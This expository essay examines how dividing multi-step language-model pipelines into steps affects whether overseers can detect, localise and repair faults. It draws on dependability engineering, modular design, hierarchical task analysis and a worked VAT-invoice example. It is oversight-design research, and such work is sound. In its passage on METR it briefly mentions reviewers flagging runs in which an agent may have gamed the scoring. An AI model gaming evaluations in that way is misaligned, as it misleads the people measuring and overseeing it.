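# Which Task Decompositions of Multi-Step AI Pipelines Let Overseers Locate and Fix Faults

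## Steps, boundaries and faults in a chain of model calls

A pipeline splits a long task into several language model calls, with later calls working from the output of earlier ones. One call might pull the complaints out of a customer's letter, a second draft an answer to each, and a third turn the answers into a reply. More elaborate pipelines are built from agents, which are models that can also use tools such as a search engine or a database. Each unit of work is a step, with its own inputs and output. A boundary is the point where one step hands its output to another, and whatever the step leaves there, such as a sentence, a filled-in form or a file, is its record. An overseer, who may be a person or a second AI system, can read the record and sometimes change it before the work continues.

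A designer can give the same task to one model call or split it among fifty, and even with five calls there are many places to put the boundaries. These choices affect cost and speed. They also affect whether an overseer notices a wrong result, can find the step that went wrong, and can fix it.

### Five decisions about one invoice

Determining value-added tax (VAT) on a cross-border invoice is a good small example. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, built a test bed for this task with 40 synthetic cases and a conventional rule engine that supplies the correct answer for each intermediate decision and for the whole case. The rules are a simplified imitation of European ones, and Santos does not claim that they match any country's law. The task has five steps.

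| Step | What it decides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Which category of goods or services each invoice line belongs to | The line descriptions |
| Jurisdiction | Which country's VAT applies | The classification, both parties' countries, and whether the customer is a business and registered for VAT |
| Rate lookup | Which rate applies | The classification and the jurisdiction |
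| Exemption check | Whether the item is exempt | The classification, the jurisdiction and a table of exemptions |
| Reverse charge | Whether the supplier charges the tax or the customer accounts for it, and how much is due | All four earlier records and the invoice lines |

Classification runs first because every other step depends on it, directly or indirectly. The rate lookup and the exemption check do not use each other's output, so they can run in parallel. Each step writes a structured record with its decision, some supporting fields and the rule it relied on.

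One worker can make several decisions. Santos assigned the same five decisions to one worker, then to two, three and five. Accuracy varied with the grouping, but not by enough to show which is best. In the five-worker version, each worker sees only what its own decision requires. For example, the worker that decides the rate sees a category and a country, but not the invoice text. A step's visible state is everything it can read, and it limits which mistakes the step can notice.

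Suppose that classification gets one line of an invoice wrong. (The invoice, the tax rates and the rules on where tax is due are invented. In Santos's main runs, classification was never the first step to fail.) A supplier in country A sells €1,000 of printed training manuals to a private customer in country B. The rules tax goods where the customer lives, and B has a reduced rate of 5 per cent for printed matter. The rules tax training services where the supplier is, and A's rate for those is 20 per cent.

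The classification step receives "training manuals" and outputs "training service". The jurisdiction step receives only the category, so it applies the rule for services and selects A. The rate lookup returns 20 per cent, which is A's correct rate for training. The exemption check finds no exemption, which is also correct for manuals in B. Because the customer is private, the last step determines that the supplier must charge the tax, and it bills €200 payable in A instead of the correct €50 payable in B.

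Four of the five steps did what they were supposed to do with the records they had. Automatic checks of the kind Santos used would probably pass all five, because they test whether the fields are present, whether the record cites a rule, and whether the decision agrees with that rule and with the other records. The wrong invoice is internally consistent, so it would not fail these tests. Only the last step has the invoice lines in its visible state, which it uses to work out the amount. It could in principle flag that a manual is not a service, but checking this is not part of its task.

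### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms used in dependability engineering, the branch of computing concerned with systems that people must be able to trust. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

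In the invoice example, the failure is the €200 bill. The errors are the wrong category, country and rate in the records. The fault is whatever made the classification step misread "training manuals", perhaps a vague instruction or a weakness in the model.

"Adjudged or hypothesized" means that somebody has to judge what the fault was. A critic could say that the real defect was a list of categories with no entry for printed training material, or the designer's decision to keep the line descriptions from the jurisdiction step. Santos ran into something like the second case by accident. An early specification left the invoice lines out of the last step's inputs, so that step could get the amounts only when an earlier worker happened to copy them into its record. With two workers, this omission broke every case that needed an amount, though no worker had reasoned badly. Santos had to correct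 the specification and rerun the main experiment. Researchers have since proposed stricter tests for blame, such as looking for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The definitions also nest. A wrong record from the classification step is a failure of that step, an error within the whole pipeline, and an external fault for the jurisdiction step. Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation in these terms. Computation inside a component turns one error into another until an error reaches the component's interface and passes into the next component. In a pipeline, that interface is the boundary between steps, where an overseer can catch the error.

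Some errors never reach the result. The system may contain redundancy, intended or accidental, or later steps may never use the wrong part of the state or may overwrite it in time. For example, if the customer in B were a VAT-registered business, so that the reverse charge applied, the supplier would charge no tax, whatever the rate lookup found. The amount on the invoice would be right even though the category and the rate were wrong.

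This is an example of masking, in which a later step hides an earlier error. (Avižienis and colleagues use "fault masking" more narrowly, for built-in compensation that operates whether or not anything has gone wrong.) This customer was lucky, but the fault is still there, and the next private customer will get the €200 bill. An overseer who checks only the amounts on invoices has had no warning, but one who reads the classification records could have caught the fault on either invoice.

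In amplification, by contrast, one error turns into several, or a small error into a large one. The 2004 taxonomy has no term for this; its closest remark is that propagation can generate several errors before a failure occurs. One wrong category produced a wrong country, a wrong rate and a wrong amount. An overseer who compares each record with the right answer will find four mistakes, three of them in steps that worked properly.

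Avižienis and colleagues also separate solid faults, which recur whenever someone recreates the conditions, from elusive ones, which may not. Language models normally sample their words with some randomness, so a model can label the same line as goods on one run and as a service on the next. An overseer who reruns a suspect step and gets the right answer therefore can't conclude that the fault is gone or that it was in another step. Santos ran every case five times in each configuration to measure this variation.

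### Noticing, finding and fixing

An overseer's work consists of detection (noticing that something is wrong), localisation (identifying the step responsible) and repair (changing that step to correct the result). Dependability engineers divide fault removal during development in nearly the same way. Avižienis and colleagues list verification, diagnosis and correction, after which the engineer verifies again in case the correction has broken something else.

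These are separate abilities, and a way of dividing the task can improve one without changing the others. In the example of the overcharged customer, if a single call reads the invoice and prints only the bill, the overseer learns of the fault from the customer's complaint but has no records to search for its source. With five records on file, the overseer can read back from the bill and find "training service" in the first record within about a minute, which is a large improvement in localisation.

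Detection has hardly improved, though. All five records had passed their checks, so without the complaint nobody would have had a reason to look at them. After the overseer enters "printed matter" in the first record, somebody still has to rerun the jurisdiction and rate steps, whose records are wrong because they used the old category. An overseer can also repair a fault without localising it, by rerunning the whole task and hoping for a better result.

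In one experiment, Santos overwrote a single record in each run with a false one in the correct format, including a plausible but wrong citation, and let the pipeline continue. Most of the designs had an orchestrator, a control program that hands out steps, checks records and orders retries. These designs replaced the planted record in about 78 per cent of cases, but their final answers were right only 31 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 83 per cent with nothing planted. Santos says this happened because the replacement could also be wrong and because later workers had often used the planted record before it was replaced.

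A single agent with no orchestrator replaced the record less often, in 58 per cent of cases, and still finished with 56 per cent of its answers right. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Santos planted the false record after the agent had written all the others, so its other answers had not drawn on the false one. This is also a pilot with one workload and one lower-cost model. The safer conclusion seems to be that replacing a false record does not always correct the result.

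A little arithmetic makes the separation clearer. For a design that repairs whole runs, Santos writes accuracy after repair as

$$\tilde{A} = A + (1 - A)\,Q,$$

where $A$ is the share of runs that come out right the first time and $Q$ is the chance that a wrong run ends up fixed. For an overseer who finds and corrects faults by hand, one can split $Q$ into the chance of detection, times the chance of localisation given detection, times the chance of repair given both. (The split and the numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from Santos.)

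Suppose accuracy without oversight, $A$, is 0.75, and the chances of detecting, localising and repairing a fault are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Then $Q$, the share of wrong runs that get corrected, is 0.12, and accuracy rises to 0.78. If new boundaries make localisation certain, $Q$ doubles to 0.24 and accuracy reaches 0.81. If localisation stays at 0.5 but detection rises to 0.9, $Q$ is 0.36 and accuracy reaches 0.84. When the overseer detects only 30% of wrong runs, $Q$ cannot exceed 0.3, however much localisation and repair improve.

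### From crowd work to AI Chains

People divided tasks like this among themselves before they did it with models. In crowd work, a requester cuts a job into small pieces and hands them to workers through an online marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Soylent, a word processor presented in 2010 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, let writers call on such workers to shorten, proofread and edit their documents. It used a pattern named Find-Fix-Verify, in which some workers mark the passages that need attention, others rewrite them, and a third group checks the rewrites. The pattern gives localisation, repair and a fresh round of detection to different people, though they look for flaws in a text rather than in one another's steps.

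Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) applied the idea to language models in *AI Chains*. They define chaining as breaking a complex task into smaller steps, each of which an independent run of a model can complete, with the output of one or more steps serving as input to the next. They proposed it partly because the models of the day did badly at multi-step reasoning and tended to repeat themselves in long texts. But they also built an interface that showed the chain as a flow chart and let users edit a step's prompt, the text passing between steps, or the connections between steps.

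Twenty people at a large software company, none of them machine-learning specialists, each did one task twice, once with the chain and once with a plain text box. The task was either rewriting blunt feedback on a presentation or making English–French flashcards. Both interfaces used the same model, Google's LaMDA. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 without it. Two raters who did not know which interface had produced each result preferred the chained one in 85 and 80 per cent of pairs.

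Participants also reran the model without changing anything, hoping for a better answer, less often with the chain (36 per cent of runs) than with the text box (51 per cent). They used single steps of the chain to trace a bad result to a local cause, which Wu and colleagues compare to unit testing, the programmer's practice of checking one component by itself.

Nine participants found the chains more complex and slower to learn, and four had trouble seeing how a change to one entry would affect the final result. The study shows that people felt more in control and produced better work when they could see and edit what passed between steps. Its larger limit as evidence about finding faults is that it included no planted faults and no count of how often participants blamed the right step.

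The analogy with crowds also has limits. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) concludes that chains need more support than crowd workflows in designing and validating subtasks, partly because a model's randomness differs from the diversity of a group of people. A chain may use the same model to produce and verify an output, whereas Soylent had a different person verify it.

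### Runs too long to read

A user could read all of a three-step chain, but this is no longer realistic for the longest runs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in the time a human expert would need, before an agent's predicted chance of success drops to a half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours.

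The figure measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, so 16 hours of human work does not imply a 16-hour log. Such a task probably still involves many steps that depend on one another. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems could easily be divided among many people. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. An early mistake in such work can affect later steps in many ways.

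One METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag the runs in which an agent may have gamed the scoring, and several human reviewers then check those runs. An overseer with a single long run has to choose which of its steps to check in much the same way.

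## Cutting a pipeline where its steps depend least on each other

The theory of modular design grew out of engineers' need to divide large programs and machines into parts that different people could work on. Its usual advice is to put the boundaries where the parts depend least on each other, so that someone can understand or change one part without studying the rest. This advice is also useful for AI pipelines, but following it strictly would leave a pipeline with no boundaries.

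### Near-decomposability

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains the idea with a building. Its outer walls are perfect insulators, the walls between rooms are good ones, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at very different temperatures. After a few hours, cubicles in the same room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

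Simon calls a system like this nearly decomposable, meaning that its subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it "in only an aggregate way". Once a room has settled, a single thermometer describes it well enough without a reading from each cubicle. Simon thought near decomposability was a large part of why people can understand complex systems. For example, someone can study how two nations interact without tracing the dealings of every citizen of one with every citizen of the other.

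In a pipeline, a step's record is like a thermometer reading. It is a single summary of everything that happened inside the step, and it is enough if later steps depend only on that record.

But errors often don't average out as heat does. One warm cubicle barely affects the room next door, whereas in the invoice example a single wrong category turned a €50 bill into a €200 one. Two steps can therefore depend strongly on each other even when only one word passes between them.

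### An index program, divided twice

The best-known argument about where to divide a program is in Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example is an indexing program that takes a set of lines and makes every "circular shift" of each one by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "hot black tea" also yields "black tea hot" and "tea hot black". It then prints all the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas treats it as a large project.

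One way to divide it is by processing stage. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word. A shift module builds a table of where each shift begins, an alphabetizing module sorts the table, and an output module prints the result. A master control module runs the others in order. Parnas thought most programmers would propose roughly this division.

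In his alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others, a principle he calls information hiding. A line storage module holds the text. Other modules can retrieve, say, the third character of the second word of line 40, but they have no access to how the module stores the characters. The shift module provides the same kind of access to shifted lines, and the alphabetizer identifies which shift comes first, second and so on. Parnas then lists five decisions that a designer might well want to change later.

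| Decision that changes | Modules to rewrite if divided by stage | Modules to rewrite if divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| The input format | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts, not the shifted lines themselves | Shift, alphabetizing, output | Shift |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Alphabetizing, output | Alphabetizer |

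The stage modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, so they all depend on how those tables are laid out. Parnas concludes that it is "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart. He proposes starting from a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each one a module that hides it.

### When dividing by stage matters for faults

Most AI pipelines, including the one for the tax task, divide work by following the flowchart. Hierarchical task analysis, a method from human-factors research, divides it by goals instead. Whether following the flowchart is a mistake depends on the kind of fault.

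Dividing a pipeline by stage works well when one stage does its job badly. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) gives the example of a manufacturer that buys raw material, forges parts and assembles them. If the product fails because the material was poor, only the purchasing stage needs to improve. A classification step that misreads "training manuals" has this kind of fault.

A defect is harder to locate and fix when it is in something several stages share. Suppose the list of categories does lack an entry for printed training material. To add one, the designer must let the classification step choose it, specify whether the jurisdiction step should apply the rule for goods or the rule for services, and add entries to the rate and exemption tables. The symptom might first appear at any of these steps, so an overseer has no good way to single out one as the source of the fault.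 Changing the storage layout in the stage version of the index program causes a similar problem.

A designer who followed Parnas would put the category definitions in one component and have every other step read them from there. Santos's test bed already does something similar for rates, which the rate worker looks up with a tool. When a rate changes, somebody can update the table behind the tool without changing the workers. Santos also considered grouping the decisions by how much their tax rules overlap, which is closer to Parnas's criterion, but left this out to vary only one thing in the experiment.

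Hiding decisions makes a run harder for overseers to follow, though. In Parnas's version, nearly every action of the program calls the line storage module, so a log would jump constantly between modules. A log divided by stage follows the order of events, so people can read back through it from a bad result. A reasonable compromise is to divide the model calls by stage and put the definitions they share into tables and tools. The choice depends on how often faults in AI pipelines are slips within a stage and how often they are defects in shared definitions, which none of these works reports.

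### Coupling and cohesion

*Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) gave programmers terms for comparing ways to divide a program into modules. One of these terms, coupling, is the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules. Coupling rises when the connection is complicated or obscure, and when it refers to something inside the other module instead of to the module as a whole.

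Coupling also depends on what one module sends to the other. Plain data couples them least. A flag that controls the other module's behavior couples them more, and a hybrid of the two, in which one module rewrites the other's code, couples them most.

Stevens and colleagues connect coupling directly to faults. Fewer connections mean fewer "paths along which changes and errors can propagate". They were especially wary of data areas that many modules share. If $M$ modules share $N$ variables, the number of such paths is

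$$N \times M(M-1),$$

because every module is exposed to every other through every variable, whether it uses that variable or not. Three modules that share 25 variables already have 150 paths. The nearest thing in a pipeline is a running transcript that every step reads and adds to. If the steps run once in a fixed order, errors can only travel forwards, which halves the count, but it still grows quickly with the number of steps.

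Cohesion, which the article also calls binding, is how strongly the contents of one module belong together. It has six levels, from coincidental (no meaningful relationship) to functional (everything contributes to a single function). Modules cut from a flowchart usually have sequential binding, the second-highest level, where the output of one piece is the input of the next. Stevens and colleagues therefore criticize dividing by stage less harshly than Parnas does. They object that a block of the flowchart may contain several functions or only part of one.

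### Counting dependencies in the tax example

A design structure matrix makes it possible to count the connections. *Introduction to DSM* describes it as a square matrix showing the relationships between a system's elements. Steward (1981), in *The design structure system*, used the approach for engineering projects whose tasks depend on each other in circles, so engineers must start from an estimate and return to it later. Ordinary planning methods such as the critical path don't deal with these circular dependencies.

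The tax task has no circuits, so its matrix is simple. An X means that the step in that row uses the record of the step in that column.

| | Classification | Jurisdiction | Rate | Exemption | Reverse charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification** | | | | | |
| **Jurisdiction** | X | | | | |
| **Rate** | X | X | | | |
| **Exemption** | X | X | | | |
| **Reverse charge** | X | X | X | X | |

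All nine dependencies are below the diagonal, so no step needs the output of a later one. But five steps make only ten pairs, so every pair is dependent except the rate lookup and the exemption check.

By a simple count of dependencies, this task is far from decomposable, partly because the reverse-charge step uses all the other records. Simon met the same difficulty in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of an economy, and he had to adjust his idea of decomposability to allow for it.

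The next table applies the matrix to the four ways in which Santos divided the decisions among workers. (The counts are an illustrative calculation from Santos's description of the dependencies.)

| Workers | How they share the decisions | Dependencies within a worker | Dependencies crossing a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five together | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | Classification and jurisdiction; the other three | 3 | 6 |
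| 3 | Classification; jurisdiction; the other three | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | One decision each | 0 | 9 |

Santos's diagram of the task would give lower numbers, because it leaves out any dependency that a longer path already implies. It has arrows from classification to jurisdiction and from jurisdiction to the rate lookup, but none directly from classification to the rate lookup. In the two-worker version, only two of its arrows cross the boundary, compared with six dependencies. The diagram is good enough for deciding what runs first, but an overseer making a repair needs all nine dependencies, since after someone corrects a category the rate may be wrong even if the country stays the same.

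Santos set the grouping rule before looking at any results. The rule merges neighbouring decisions without changing their order and, for two workers, places the boundary halfway through the layers of the dependency diagram. There are five ways to split this task in two so that one worker finishes before the other starts. Santos's split has 6 crossings and the others have 4, 4, 5 and 5, so choosing by fewest crossings would rank it last. It was at least as accurate as the other groupings in the experiment, but Santos did not test the four splits with fewer crossings.

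Taken literally, the rule to minimise crossings always favours one undivided block, because such a block has no internal boundaries. If the designer requires two workers and ignores the running order, giving either the rate lookup or the exemption check its own worker produces the fewest crossings, at three. This leaves the other four decisions in one large block, with nothing inside it for an overseer to inspect.

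A designer can ask a single worker to write down its intermediate decisions, and Santos required all five records from the one-worker version. But that worker can see the whole invoice, so it may not have worked out the rate from the category it wrote down. A separate rate worker can use only the records.

### Records that a reviewer can judge

Fault finding therefore needs a second criterion. An overseer should be able to judge what crosses a boundary, preferably without redoing the work that produced it.

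Another of Simon's examples shows how much this is worth. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so opening it by blind trial and error takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the job takes about five hundred. The lock has ten separate parts in both cases, but the division is useless to the burglar until there is a way to tell whether a single dial is right. (Dials are also easier than tax decisions, because a burglar can set them in any order. Nobody can say whether "country A" is right before settling the category.)

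Two splits with the same number of crossings can differ in how much a reviewer must check and how early they can correct a mistake. In the tax task, two splits have four crossings. One puts the boundary straight after classification, where a single record crosses and four later steps use it. The reviewer has one category to compare with the invoice line, and can correct it before it causes errors in later steps. The other puts the boundary just before the reverse-charge step, where four records cross and that step uses them all. The reviewer has four decisions to check there, and if the category is wrong, the other three may already be wrong because of it.

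The form of the record also affects how easily a reviewer can check it. A reviewer can judge the category "training service" in a few seconds when it appears next to the invoice line "training manuals". A page of reasoning that ends in the same category counts as the same crossing but takes much longer to judge. A reviewer who sees the category without the invoice line has nothing to judge it against. Stevens and colleagues came close to this criterion when they recommended observability, "the ability to easily perceive how and why actions occur", but they mentioned it only as an additional consideration after simplicity.

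In Santos's main runs of the tax task, a review after classification would have caught nothing because the first mistakes came later, even though that boundary looks like the best single cut for an overseer. The wider workers tended to make their first mistake at the jurisdiction step, and the five single-decision workers at the reverse-charge step. A designer would need to know where faults arise before deciding which boundary to review, and moving the boundaries can change where faults arise.

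### Design rules

Some decisions can't be hidden, because the parts have to agree on them. Baldwin and Clark call these design rules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* explains that decisions inside a hidden module do not affect other modules, whereas visible modules embody the rules that designers of hidden modules must obey. Baldwin and Clark (2000) attribute much of the computer industry's growth to this arrangement, which let designers experiment with their own part of a computer as long as they kept to the rules.

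In the tax pipeline, the design rules include the list of categories, the format of each record and the requirement to cite a tax rule. These rules determine what can cross a boundary, and so what information a reviewer will have. They can also be wrong. Santos's early specification, for example, omitted the invoice lines. Checking individual workers doesn't fix a faulty rule.

Baldwin has since applied the theory to AI. According to the podcast The Innovation Show, she argues that companies must treat AI agents as modules in an architecture and map the tasks and transfers in their workflows, which most companies have never done. This is sensible advice about where to start, but it isn't evidence that the resulting boundaries help anyone find faults.

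### How far the comparison with software holds

Modular design was mainly a way to make change easier. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give it three purposes, none of which is finding faults: to make complexity manageable, to allow parallel work and to accommodate an uncertain future. Parnas opens his paper with a passage from a 1970 textbook, according to which people will be able to trace errors to specific modules, but his own list of expected benefits includes only shorter development time, flexibility and comprehensibility.

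The benefit for repair follows fairly directly, because a repair is a change, and a good division confines changes. The benefits for detection and localisation are more of a guess. Parnas's case rests on a small example and some class projects, and he calls his verdict on comprehensibility a "subjective judgment".

Modularity can also reduce performance. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004) reports the view that designers favour modular structures when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. Whitney (2005) points out in *Physical Limits to Modularity* that physics may even leave designers of mechanical products no choice of modules. A pipeline has no such physical limits, and a designer can quickly change the boundaries between its steps.

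Moving a boundary between pipeline steps changes what each model call reads when the pipeline runs, and may change its answers, so a designer can't place boundaries purely for the reviewer's convenience. Parnas did not have to worry about this. He notes that his two versions of the index program could be identical once assembled, because the division exists for the people who write and maintain the code.

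Software interfaces are also much stricter than those between AI steps. A request to Parnas's line storage module returns one character, and if a caller breaks the rules for making requests, the program jumps to an error-handling routine. An orchestrator can likewise reject a record with a missing field, but it can't as easily check what the text implies. Suppose the classification record includes a note that the buyer "appears to be a reseller". The jurisdiction step might treat the customer as a business because of that note, even though the customer field contradicts this. The matrix wouldn't show the note's influence, because its single X for this pair of steps is supposed to stand for the category.

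The text a language model receives is partly data and partly instruction. A record containing "apply the reduced rate" can change both what the next step works on and how it behaves, which resembles the hybrid coupling that Stevens and colleagues ranked as the strongest kind. Passing a category chosen from a short, fixed list limits this effect much more than passing free text. Steps that share a context can also pick up earlier material that no step explicitly passed to them.

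Information hiding needs some adapting for pipelines. Parnas wanted an interface to reveal as little as possible about a module's inner workings. He counted it as a design error that he had specified the order in which his shift module lists the shifts, because this ruled out some ways of building it. But a specified order might have helped someone testing the module, since it leaves only one correct list to compare with. In a pipeline, the next step and the reviewer can receive different information. The designer can pass only the category to the jurisdiction step and keep the invoice line and the reason for the choice on file for the reviewer.

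## Cutting a pipeline the way task analysts break down human work

Counting dependencies always favours one undivided block, so designers can't use it to decide how far to divide a task. Since the 1960s, human-factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment and procedures, have divided tasks to find out where people are likely to go wrong. In their main method, hierarchical task analysis, how far they divide a task depends on the risk of failure. Several recent projects have applied this method to work that people share with AI.

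### Goals, operations and plans

Annett and his colleagues developed the method to train people who controlled processes in steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion studies recorded workers' movements, which missed most of what mattered in jobs that consisted of monitoring and deciding. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) explains that the analyst starts from goals instead of activities because people may reach the same goal by different routes. A goal is a state that somebody can check, such as "the invoice shows the right VAT". The analyst splits it into subgoals, which must cover the whole goal without overlapping.

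The basic unit of the analysis is an operation, which has four parts. Annett illustrates it with hammering a nail, and the jurisdiction step from the tax example has the same four parts.

| Part of the operation | Hammering a nail | Jurisdiction step |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The nail is flush with the wood | The record names the country whose VAT applies |
| Input, which makes the goal active | The nail sticks out | The classification record is ready |
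| Action | Hammer | Apply the rule for that category and customer |
| Feedback, which shows that the goal is met | The nail is flush | None that shows the country is right |

The last cell is the most interesting because, in the training manuals case, the first sign that the country was wrong was the customer's complaint. Annett thinks people often underestimate problems with feedback, partly because they describe tasks as "do x" instead of "achieve state x". These problems are worse when feedback arrives long after the action.

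A plan states the order of the operations and the conditions for carrying them out. It may be a fixed sequence, a choice between branches, or several operations carried out at the same time. Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout in which "enter price" splits into five operations. The cashier chooses among them depending on whether the goods are loose, the bar code is missing, or the bar code fails to scan.

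In Annett's notation, ">" means "then" and ":" joins operations whose order doesn't matter. If the steps of the tax task are numbered in the order they appeared earlier, the plan is 1 > 2 > 3:4 > 5. A designer could also add a condition, for example to skip the rate lookup when the customer accounts for the tax.

In a pipeline, the orchestrator carries out the plan, so the plan can contain a fault too. If the condition for skipping the rate lookup is wrong, a private customer's invoice may go out without tax even though every step that ran worked correctly. An overseer who inspects only the steps' records will have trouble finding this fault.

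### When to stop dividing

An analyst could keep dividing operations forever. In 1967, Annett and Duncan proposed stopping when the probability of failure, $p$, multiplied by the cost of failure, $c$, is acceptable. Analysts often have to estimate both numbers. Some large organisations instead use a fixed number of levels, but Annett objects that this gives too much detail for some parts of a task and too little for others.

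Suppose a company accepts an expected loss of up to €1 per invoice from any one operation. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

| Operation | $p$ | $c$ | $p \times c$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate lookup | 0.03 | €30 | €0.90 | Stop |
| Jurisdiction | 0.02 | €300 | €6.00 | Divide |
| – choose the rule that applies | 0.018 | €300 | €5.40 | Divide again or find a remedy |
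| – read off the country under that rule | 0.002 | €300 | €0.60 | Stop |

The rate lookup fails more often than the jurisdiction step, but a wrong rate only requires a corrected invoice. If the jurisdiction step picks the wrong country, the company pays tax to one government and still owes it to another. The analyst therefore leaves the rate lookup whole and divides the jurisdiction step. Dividing it shows that nearly all the risk lies in choosing the rule. Annett says the obvious reason to stop dividing is that the analyst has found the source of error and can propose a remedy. Here the remedy might be a table that gives the rule for each combination of category and customer, so that no model has to choose it.

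Dividing a step does not by itself reduce the risk. The two parts of the jurisdiction step still add up to €6. If the analyst split the choice of rule into six equally risky parts, each would come to €0.90 and pass the test, even though nothing had been fixed. The threshold only makes sense if the analyst also tracks the total.

The rule also needs some care in a pipeline because its logic assumes that component errors are uncorrelated. Annett traces this logic to the principle that the variances of uncorrelated errors in a complex system add up, so reducing the largest source of error helps most. For example, independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to give 5. Removing the larger error reduces the total to 3, while removing the smaller one reduces it only to 4.

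One wrong category can make three later records wrong, so errors in a pipeline are not independent. A designer who counts how often each record is wrong will overestimate $p$ for the later steps and may divide a step that works well. It is better to measure $p$ with correct inputs and include the later damage in $c$, which raises the figure for classification and lowers it for the steps that depend on it.

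Splitting a model call can also change its answers. The values of $p$ for the two halves may not add up to the old one, so the designer has to measure $p$ again for each half. The analysis can still be finer than the pipeline. A designer might list the two parts of the jurisdiction step separately in the analysis, put the first in a table and leave the rest in one call.

Results also depend heavily on the analyst. Annett describes a study of students who learned the method and then analysed making a cup of tea or painting a door. They did poorly, particularly at building the hierarchy. A second group with more training did better but still had problems. In a survey of task analyses in the defence industry, only half gave a stopping rule. Annett also says that analysts "rarely, if ever" report tests of the explanations behind their recommendations. Two competent designers could easily divide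 the same tax task at different points.

### Predicting errors with SHERPA

The stopping rule uses the probability and severity of a mistake, but an overseer also needs to know where somebody could still catch it. Embrey's Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), devised in the 1980s, adds those recovery points to the task analysis, and industry has used it widely. British sites with major accident hazards must analyse their critical tasks for human failures, and Henderson and Hunter, in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, trace most versions of that analysis back to SHERPA.

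The analyst classifies each operation at the bottom of the hierarchy as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each type has a list of error modes. A check, for example, may be missing, incomplete or done on the wrong object. Someone who knows the work decides which modes are credible. For each one, the analyst records its consequences, which later operation could recover the error, how likely and how serious it is, and what might prevent it.

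The row below does this for the classification step. (It is an illustration, and the ratings are guesses.)

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | Choose a category for each invoice line |
| Type | Selection |
| Error | Wrong selection: "training manuals" becomes a training service |
| Consequence | Wrong country, rate and amount |
| Recovery | The reverse-charge step, if its instructions include comparing each category with its invoice line; otherwise none |
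| Probability | Low |
| Criticality | Medium |
| Remedy | Add that comparison, or have a reviewer check the category next to the line |

The recovery column is the most useful one for choosing boundaries. If it is empty for a serious error, the designer can put a review straight after the operation or give a later step more information, though the second option increases the coupling between steps.

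*Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* (Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2022) gives a practical example of such a table. The researchers watched pharmacy staff for 12 hours and then worked through the dispensing task with seven experienced pharmacists. They identified 88 potential errors, and the most common type was a missed check, with 19. In one entry, the pharmacist doesn't confirm that all the prescriptions in a basket belong to the same patient, so two people's medicines end up in one bag. The recovery point is a later check of the bag label.

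But the bag-label check has its own row, where the pharmacists rated its omission as medium probability and high criticality. How well a recovery point catches errors depends on the check actually performed there. A pipeline therefore can't rely on its reverse-charge step to catch a wrong category if that step is told to compare the category with the invoice but often skips the comparison.

SHERPA has at least had some testing against real errors. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber asked students to predict the mistakes people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine, then compared the predictions with nine types of error seen in 75 purchases. The 36 students who used SHERPA predicted more of the real errors than the 36 with only general training in human error, but also more errors that never happened. When another group of students repeated the analysis, their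 results correlated only moderately from one occasion to the next (0.4 to 0.6).

These results support the list of error modes more than the division of the task, because Stanton and Baber gave the SHERPA students a finished task analysis. Each false alarm may also waste an overseer's time on a review that finds nothing.

Working through operations one at a time can also miss faults that lie outside any single operation. A row-by-row analysis could overlook the invoice lines missing from Santos's early specification, for example, because the specification is not an operation and has no row. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, concludes that researchers must move beyond individual errors to failures of whole systems.

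### Adding AI to the task analysis

Annett says the concept of an operation applies equally to a human or a machine operator, and analysts now write hierarchies that contain both. *A Conceptual Framework for Human-AI Collaborative Genome Annotation* (2025) divides the work of identifying genes and their functions until each subtask is a single operation, then assigns each subtask to a person or an AI according to their capabilities. *Human Tool* (2026) prompts a language model to break a goal into tasks and subtasks and to label each one as AI execution or user participation.

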